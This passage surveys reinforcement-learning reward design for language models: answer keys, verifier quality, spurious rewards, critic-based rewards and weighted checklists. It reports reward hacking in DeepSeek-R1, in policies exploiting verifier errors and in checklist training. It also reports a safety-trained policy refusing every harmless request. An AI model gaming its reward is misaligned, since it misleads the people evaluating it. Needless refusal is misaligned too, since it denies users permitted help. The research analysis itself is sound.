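Y beats X and Z beats Y on correctness, because each pair is close on helpfulness. But X beats Z on helpfulness, where it leads by 1.2. Allowing such cycles may help to describe real preferences, but it is less useful in a reward, because each answer wins one comparison and loses one. If the tree is equally confident in each result, all three answers get the same average and their advantages are zero.

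The reward also stays the same if the policy makes an explanation slightly more correct without moving any of its comparisons across a threshold. Kalra and Brown's suspicion about hard rewards in Atari would apply here, although comparing an answer with many others gives it more thresholds to cross. A policy could also exploit mistakes in the predicted ratings, which come from the same 27-billion-parameter network as before. The tree would show that an answer won on helpfulness, but not why the network gave it that helpfulness rating.

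Only a training run could show how much these problems matter, and Li's post reports no reinforcement learning. The post announced a technical report "to release soon". A limited search in October 2026 found no such report, no independent replication and no policy trained with these models, though any of them may exist.

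## Answer keys as the whole reward, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. The term describes a simple method already in use, which gives the policy a fixed reward for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong one. The trained verifiers of 2021 predicted whether a solution would match the answer key, whereas RLVR rewards the match itself, without a learned model in between.

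### Tülu 3

For question $x$ and answer $y$, the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training maximises the average of $v(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Lambert and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 after some pilot runs. Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ affects which policy is best, so a reward of 10 with a $\beta$ of 0.05 has the same optimum as a reward of 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.005.

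The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Some came from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For GSM8K, the program took the last number in the answer and compared it with the key. The models had already been through imitation and DPO, and the table gives their scores before and after RLVR. (The tests for the largest model used slightly different settings.)

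| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | Checkable instructions | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

The gains were modest and mostly limited to the rewarded skills. The 70-billion-parameter policy hardly moved from its starting point, probably because of a low learning rate. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests, so even an accurate answer key doesn't prevent declines in skills it doesn't test. Average scores generally fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

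Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward, but the results were noisier, and the verifiable reward alone did better on GSM8K. They still used a general reward model as the starting point for PPO's value model, because training worked best that way.

### DeepSeek-R1

Two months later DeepSeek showed how much a large model could improve with the same kind of reward and no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers skipped imitation because they suspected human solutions would limit what the policy explored. People often leave their checks and second thoughts out of a written solution.

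The rewards for accuracy and format had equal weight. For programming problems, which have no single answer to match, a program ran the policy's code against a set of test cases. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks partly because of reward hacking and partly because a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of computing and complicates the run. *DeepSeek-R1* also contrasts tree search with the trained model, which writes briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. The model tries an approach, checks it and starts again within a single answer, so it partly searches for a solution without a search tree.

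R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7 per cent. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the run cost about $202,000, excluding the base model's training.

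R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at open-ended tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model in four stages. The table includes AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
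| R1-Zero | answer key and format only | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | imitation of thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | imitation of about 800,000 selected answers | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1, stage 4 | reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

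In stage 2, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the model's coding score.

In the last stage, rules still scored answers to reasoning questions, while one of two reward models scored answers to general questions. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts, each with an answer marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model also read the reasoning.

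This stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general questions and their reward models only in the last 400, because longer training led to reward hacking. The paper documents a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The 400 steps with these reward models were enough to raise the AlpacaEval score by 25 points, while the AIME score rose by less than two. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September.

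### How much the labels teach

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the base model already had much of the necessary ability, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power brought it out. If so, training might need very few labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on a single question. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics question improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. It also reports that a synthetic question combining several subjects did better than any natural one, and that training on one question gave better results than training on larger data sets.

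A single question still provides a lot of feedback. If the policy writes 16 answers per step for 1,000 steps, the program marks 16,000 attempts. The policy has to solve the question some of the time but not every time, because the advantages are all zero if its answers are all right or all wrong. One stored answer cannot contain the physics or biology that the test questions require, so the reward must mostly be making the policy use knowledge and methods it already has.

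A stranger result came from Shao and colleagues in 2025. As *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts, they showed that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially when the rewards are random or wrong. To see why this is surprising, let $m$ be the chance that the marking rejects a right answer and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average, right answers then earn more than wrong ones by

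$$(1 - m) - f$$

For a perfect answer key this gap is 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests a random reward, which gives every answer a 50% chance of scoring 1, so $m$ and $f$ are both 0.5 and the gap is 0. It also tests an inverted reward, which gives 1 only to wrong answers, so the gap is −1. A third reward uses the model's most common wrong answer as the key. On average, the random reward should not push the policy towards right answers, and the other two should push it away from them.

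*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes such unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions in earlier training. Reinforcement learning might then raise the test score by making the model recite remembered answers more often, without improving its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies layers inside the model that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule alone cannot establish memorisation, because better reasoning could produce the same change.

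*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on leaked questions. In its account, random rewards combined with the limit on each training step mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The updates from random rewards cancel on average, but the limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If it caps increases at 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The cap does not restrict a token at 0.9, because 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Over many steps, this can make the policy more certain of what it already tends to write.

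A policy can raise its score by becoming more certain, without any information from the labels. If it answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and becomes so certain that it always gives its most common answer, it will be right every time. The same change would lower its score on a question where its most common answer is wrong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* warns that a policy with low entropy can settle on poor solutions, and treats controlling entropy as a way to stabilise training rather than a substitute for real rewards.

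Both explanations could be partly true. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its data was clean because none of it appears in the training sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that does not rule out copies or paraphrases on ordinary web pages. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its own training data, but acknowledges that its filter could miss paraphrases because it only found matching passages. The spurious results also come from particular models, and another family with different habits and training data may not respond the same way.

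A newer test provides some evidence against memorisation in DeepSeek's case. The base model's data ended in July 2024, before the Chinese mathematical olympiad that DeepSeek used as a test. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on it, compared with 43.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. A single competition has few questions, but a gap of 45 points is too large to be luck. R1-Zero could therefore solve new problems, but measuring how much of the improvement required correct rewards would take a matching run with random rewards.

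### How good the checking is

Researchers can also test how much correct rewards matter by changing the program or model that marks the answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The answers to their questions are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which have many equivalent forms. A widely used rule-based checker, math-verify, failed to recognise $-4ni$ and $-4in$ as equal when the two answers also used different typesetting for $i$.

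They compared math-verify, a rule-based checker, with OpenAI's o3, which they prompted to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. They sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 that only o3 accepted and 100 that only math-verify accepted, and had two people label each one. The two people agreed on 168 answers. Of these, o3 was right on 94.05 per cent and math-verify on the rest. Among the same 168, math-verify rejected 70 of the 75 answers that were equivalent to the reference and accepted 88 of the 93 that were not.

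These percentages cover only disputed cases, so they don't show how often the two disagree or how often both make the same mistake. A training run is a better test of whether the difference matters. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three verifiers, using two sets of questions. One set came from mathematics competitions and had mostly numerical answers. The other was their own Principia Collection, whose answers are all mathematical objects. The model's average test score was 13.3 before training.

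| Verifier | Right in the disputed cases | Score after competition questions | Score after Principia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5-billion-parameter model) | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model) | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference when the answers were numbers, but when they were mathematical objects, it determined whether the policy improved a lot, improved slightly or got worse. This is evidence that the content of the reward can matter greatly even for a Qwen model, although none of these runs used a random reward.

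The poor result for general-verifier is surprising because the verifier was right in more than four fifths of the disputed cases. Random errors would not explain it. If the verifier rejected 10 per cent of right answers and accepted 20 per cent of wrong ones regardless of how they were written, right answers would still earn 0.7 more on average than wrong ones, so training would be noisier but would still favour right answers. But if a verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy may learn to write that kind more often, which raises the verifier's error rate during training. About 17 per cent of the answers that general-verifier accepted in the test were wrong, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Exploitation of such errors is a likely cause of the decline, but Aggarwal and colleagues conclude only that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage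 training.

The answer key can also be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the Principia questions and answered each one eight times, and the researchers kept an answer as the reference only if at least five attempts were equivalent. The vote removes occasional slips, but a mistake that the model makes consistently becomes the key. The policy then earns 1 for giving that wrong answer and 0 for a right one, as with the third spurious reward. In the most successful run, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the questions, supplied the key and marked the answers, but the policy seems to have learned more than how to agree with it. The policy's score on the 2025 AIME, for which people set the questions and answers, rose from 10.2 to 24.0 per cent.

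Programming problems have a similar difficulty, because contest websites do not publish all their test cases. While preparing solutions for R1 to imitate, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated new tests. It discarded tests that failed solutions known to be correct, then selected tests that caught solutions known to be wrong. A program that passes can still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

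Multiple-choice questions make checking almost trivial, but they turned out to be poor training material. Aggarwal and colleagues generated questions on the same subjects with three kinds of answer and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on each kind separately:

| Answers in training | Tests with mathematical objects | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | AIME 2024 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
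| Mathematical objects | 29.66 | 43.56 | 22.71 | 31.80 |
| Numbers | 27.34 | 43.50 | 26.98 | 31.19 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 29.29 | 17.71 | 25.15 |

The model trained on multiple-choice questions did worst even on a multiple-choice test. A model can earn rewards on such questions by guessing correctly, as in the STaR experiments, or by working backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from one set of test questions, o3's score fell from 69.1 to 62.9 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 69.3 to 55.6. A verifier can mark every answer correctly and still provide a weak signal, because a matching answer is weak evidence of how the policy found it. DeepSeek's training questions for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each.

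The difference between objects and numbers was much smaller, and each did better on some tests. A model trained on both together scored 29.92, lower than a model trained on either alone, but merging the parameters of the two separately trained models produced a model that scored 33.23.

### Demonstrations without a verifier

For many tasks there is no final answer to match, but there are plenty of good examples, such as highly rated replies on question-and-answer websites. Imitation can use them directly, but the examples seldom include the reasoning behind them. The probability that a reasoning model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

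$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

Training cannot raise this probability directly because there are far too many chains to add up. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour. Its method, RARO, trains a critic to tell the expert's answers from the policy's, and rewards the policy for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's.

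In its simplest form, the critic sees one answer at a time and decides who wrote it. This becomes unstable as the policy improves. Once the policy writes as well as the expert, the critic can only guess, and the policy's reward is a coin toss, just like the random rewards given to Qwen2.5-Math. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic both answers to the same question and let it choose one or declare a tie. The rewards are

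| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ | $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ |
| Chooses the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

where the developer sets each $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert has written an explanation of the train times for a child, and the policy writes 16 explanations that are just as good. A critic that has to choose would pick winners at random, and training would reinforce some explanations and discourage others for no reason. If it declares 16 ties, every explanation earns the same reward and the policy stays where it is.

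One language model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory, and GRPO trains it on a mixture of the two tasks. RARO also trains the critic on answers from earlier in training, because it could otherwise lose the ability to detect an old fault, and the policy could again be rewarded for that fault. Christiano and colleagues needed people to keep comparing examples of the policy's current behaviour, whereas RARO produces new comparisons automatically because the source of each answer is already known.

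The experiments compared RARO with other methods that use demonstrations but no verifier, including plain imitation and repeated rounds of DPO. On Countdown, a task of combining four whole numbers to make 24, RARO was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than the best of these methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and nearly matched training with a verifier. On general mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, it led by 8.2 points. On poetry, its win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's.

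The mathematics results are not fully independent of answer keys, because the expert's answer in each pair shows the critic a correct result, and the critic can learn to check whether the policy's result matches it. Poetry has no such result to compare and is closer to the method's intended use, but GPT-5 was the only judge of the poems, so the experiment cannot show whether people would prefer them too. The critic is also a learned reward, so if it recognises experts by their style, the policy can earn rewards by copying that style.

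Some related methods don't use a critic. Cai and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) and by Gurung and Lapata (2025), who base the reward on the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after reasoning. If a chain of reasoning about the train raises the probability of "17:15" from 0.2 to 0.9, it gets a high reward, and no program has to find or compare the final answer. This suits short answers. For a long explanation, the reward depends on the expert's exact words, so reasoning that leads to an equally clear explanation in different words may get very little reward.

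## Weighted checklists, 2024 to 2026

Many questions have no single answer for a program to match, but people can still list what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A good answer calculates the full requirement, recommends a much smaller first dose, and explains that correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A weighted checklist, usually called a rubric, lists these points as criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge checks each criterion separately, and the weighted verdicts are combined into a single reward.

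Developers can write the criteria themselves, ask experts to write them, or have a language model write a new list for every question. A language model usually judges the answers too, although programs are better at checking criteria that require exact counting, such as a word limit. A checklist can give full marks to an answer that makes the same points as an expert's in different words, unlike a reward based on the probability of the expert's exact words.

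### The weighted sum and the train example

Suppose a question has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. Let $c_j(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A weighted checklist with a single criterion, "matches the stored answer", is the same as an answer key. For the train question, a developer might give a weight of 3 to the right arrival time, 2 to showing the steps, and 2 to an explanation suited to a child.

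| Answer | Right time (3) | Steps shown (2) | Suited to a child (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.40 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.57 | +0.20 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 | −1.40 |

Training on these rewards makes C, a wrong answer, more probable and B, a right answer, less probable. The judge has made no mistake, and the right time has the largest weight, but that weight is only 3, while the two lesser criteria are worth 4 together. Any weight above 4 for the right time would put B ahead, but the developer would have to raise it again after adding more criteria about style. In 2026 researchers turned to gates, which let the other criteria count only if the answer gives the right time.

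A published checklist from Gunjal and colleagues' science questions can also score a wrong answer above the reference answer. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is one sentence that names ethanol. A language model wrote seven criteria, and only one covers the choice of solvent. In training, Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7 and Optional 0.3, and avoiding a named pitfall earned 0.9. An answer that chose benzene but met the other six criteria would score 0.81, while the reference answer would score about 0.36. A wrong answer would probably fail some of the other criteria too, but it could fail two of them and still outscore the reference.

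Dividing by the total weight puts the rewards for different questions on the same scale, but it does not change the advantages in GRPO because the common divisor cancels out. Similarly, a negative weight that subtracts 4 points for a wrong time has the same effect within a group as a positive weight that adds 4 points for a right one, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant.

Clipping the reward changes this. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, train models to support hospital decisions with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. They add up the points $p_i$ of every criterion the answer meets, divide by the positive points only, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

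$$r(y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i \text{ met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}\right)$$

If the train checklist also had a criterion worth −4 for giving a wrong time, C would score (4 − 4)/7 = 0, and D would score −4/7, which becomes 0. The advantages would then be +1.57 for A, +0.17 for B and −0.87 for both C and D. Training would favour the right answers but no longer distinguish a clear wrong answer from a terse wrong one.

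### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI used weighted criteria to train safe behaviour before researchers applied them to reasoning. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI said it had used the method in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4.

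Mu and colleagues first used human comparisons to teach the policy when to refuse, but it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. They had to add more low-ranked refusals to the data and retrain the reward model.

Their alternative begins with simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model answers yes or no to each statement, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. Training adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

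$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to artificial comparisons. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality. For a request the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The weights then had to put the answers in the right order. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, the loss was

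$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this hinge loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Each type of response had only 18 to 23 features, so fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. Policies trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than those trained with fitted weights.

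Members of the research team then judged answers from three policies without knowing which policy produced each one. The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

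The policy trained with rules refused far fewer harmless requests than the one trained with human labels, though it was slightly less safe. Its safety lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only policy is not much larger than the standard errors, which were 0.7 and 0.8. The safety improvement is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where Llama Guard, an outside safety classifier, passed 85.7 per cent of answers from the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2 per cent from the policy trained with rules and 98.8 per cent from the one trained with human labels.

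Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective work such as essays, where the rules are difficult to write. Safety rules also apply to whole classes of requests, whereas the points a good answer should contain usually differ from question to question.

### Criteria for each question

In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO with a separate checklist for every question. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

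The paper tested two ways to combine the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole checklist, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. The baselines were a judge that rated the answer from 1 to 10 without a checklist, a judge that compared it with the reference answer, and a fixed list of four general criteria such as being correct and concise.

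Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gains over the judge without a checklist were up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond. The four general criteria did worse than checklists for individual questions. Gunjal and colleagues consider explicit weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. With implicit aggregation, a person can read the criteria but cannot see how the judge weighed them.

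In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Physicians had already written criteria for these prompts, so the researchers could compare those criteria with ones written by a model.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with the reference answer | 31.7% |
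| Model-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' checklist | 34.8% |
| Model-written checklist based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost exactly as much as showing it a checklist written without one. The difference was 0.3 points, which does not support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even the weakest checklist was significantly better than the reference answer. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and a model with access to the reference wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians'. HealthBench favours this kind of training because it also scores answers with checklists, and in the main experiments the same model was the judge in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is therefore stronger evidence that the policy learned something beyond how to satisfy a checklist.

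The exact weights seemed to matter little. In another set of runs, the score was 37.2 per cent with the full checklists, 38.8 without the importance labels and 34.9 with only the Essential criteria. Without error estimates, the 1.6-point gain from removing the labels could easily be chance, but these results don't suggest that careful weighting caused the improvement.

### Criteria drawn from failed answers

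Also in July 2025, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues published *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which introduced a way to write criteria without reference answers. They collected answers of varying quality from four small Qwen models, then had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model list the ways an answer could fail and give each resulting criterion a weight from 0 to 100. A model asked to write a checklist directly from the instruction tends to repeat the instruction in pieces. In a manual comparison of 50 checklists, they preferred the ones based on failures 56 per cent of the time and the direct ones 38 per cent.

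They produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each criterion 25 times, from 0 to 100, and they averaged the scores. If a program could check the criterion exactly, they averaged its result with the model's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted total as the better of each pair, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. Because DPO uses only the order of the two answers, the weights mattered only when they changed which answer had the higher total.

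The other methods in the table used the same procedure with a different way of choosing the better answer. Skywork is a reward model from the family that Li's decision-tree model started from. The first three tests measure whether a model follows constraints in an instruction, and the last two measure its win rate on general requests.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
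|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge model, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five scores. The paper's title overstates these results, since Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The fairest comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because it was the same 72-billion-parameter model and also gave 25 scores. For one request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a perfect translation and a string of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

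The checklist was nevertheless worse than both reward models at picking the better answer on RewardBench. On reasoning, it scored 88.5 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for Skywork. Accuracy on comparisons again poorly predicted how useful a reward would be in training.

Early versions of the method also led to reward hacking, with the policy sometimes writing a high-level overview instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added the same criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It required the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. The judging took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per criterion instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

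### More reward levels and less judge noise

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for splitting a judgement into several criteria. An answer key can give only two rewards. With $M$ yes-or-no criteria, there are $2^M$ combinations of verdicts and up to that many different rewards. The three criteria for the train question have eight combinations but only six different rewards, because two of the criteria have the same weight. The extra reward levels are most useful early in training, when an answer key would give zero to nearly every answer in a group. Partial credit can separate a poor answer from a useless one, but it also let C overtake B.

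Their other argument concerns errors by the judge. Suppose the error on each criterion averages zero and has variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are independent of each other. The variance of the error in the reward is then

$$\tau^2\, \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}$$

With $M$ equal weights, the error variance is $\tau^2/M$. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, it is $17\tau^2/49$, so the typical error is about 59 per cent of that on a single criterion. The error is smaller because the judge's errors in opposite directions on different criteria partly cancel.

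Averaging also shrinks the differences between answers. If a checklist has nine equally weighted criteria and two answers differ on only one, their true rewards differ by one ninth, while the typical error falls only to a third of $\tau$. Relative to the error, the gap is a third as large as it would be if that criterion were the whole reward. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that judge noise does the most harm when the rewards in a group are nearly the same, because GRPO then magnifies the noise.

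The calculation fails if the judge's errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$ and the weights are equal, the variance becomes

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, three criteria reduce the variance by a third, ten reduce it by 45 per cent, and no number of criteria can reduce it by more than half. Errors could be correlated for answer C, because its friendly tone might lead a judge to approve the steps and overlook the wrong time. Correlation is probably more likely when one call to the judge scores the entire checklist, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment. They state that correlated and systematic errors do not average out, but did not measure such errors.

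Gunjal and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much averaging helps. Their explicit method added up separate verdicts, so it should have benefited most from averaging, but a single overall rating worked better. The hand-set weights may have made the explicit method worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

To test their approach, Bhattarai and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with 5 to 10 grading criteria. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. A 20-billion-parameter judge also saw the source passage, so it could penalise unsupported claims. Each training step required scoring 2,048 answers, so using a smaller model to judge answers than to write the questions saved a lot of computation.

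| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out checklists | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

A model trained to imitate answers from the same documents scored only 41.8 per cent on the held-out checklists. The same judge scored answers in training and testing, so some of the gain on the checklists may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The other four tests don't have this problem. On GPQA, the starting model scored no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so part of the improvement could come from handling the format better. These results come from one run, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on a single overall score. The experiment therefore shows that a checklist reward can work, but not that extra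 levels or reduced noise explain why.

### Weak criteria and weak judges

A model that writes criteria needs information about the right answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave it a reference answer, Bhattarai and colleagues gave it a document, and Nagar and colleagues gave it the patient's later hospital records, which the policy did not receive. If the question was whether to change a drug dose, the criteria could reflect what the doctors did. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, to make it more likely that the doctors' decisions were good. The criteria may still not reward a sound decision that differs from what these doctors chose.

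When Gunjal and colleagues removed the reference answers, the choice of model to write the criteria made a modest difference. Criteria written by GPT-4o led to a HealthBench score of 34.2 per cent, compared with 32.7 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 31.9 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Reference answers helped more than the larger size did, raising the score with o3-mini's criteria from 32.4 to 35.9. Even the 7-billion-parameter model's criteria led to a much higher score than the 23.9 per cent from a judge's rating alone.

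Models can also get the direction of a criterion wrong. Among the pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' data, one medical criterion describes making a mistake (failing to mention the risks of overcorrection) and one science criterion describes avoiding a mistake, yet both have a weight of −1. A program that added up the weights of the criteria met would penalise a science answer for avoiding the mistake. For training, the researchers phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake always earned credit. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

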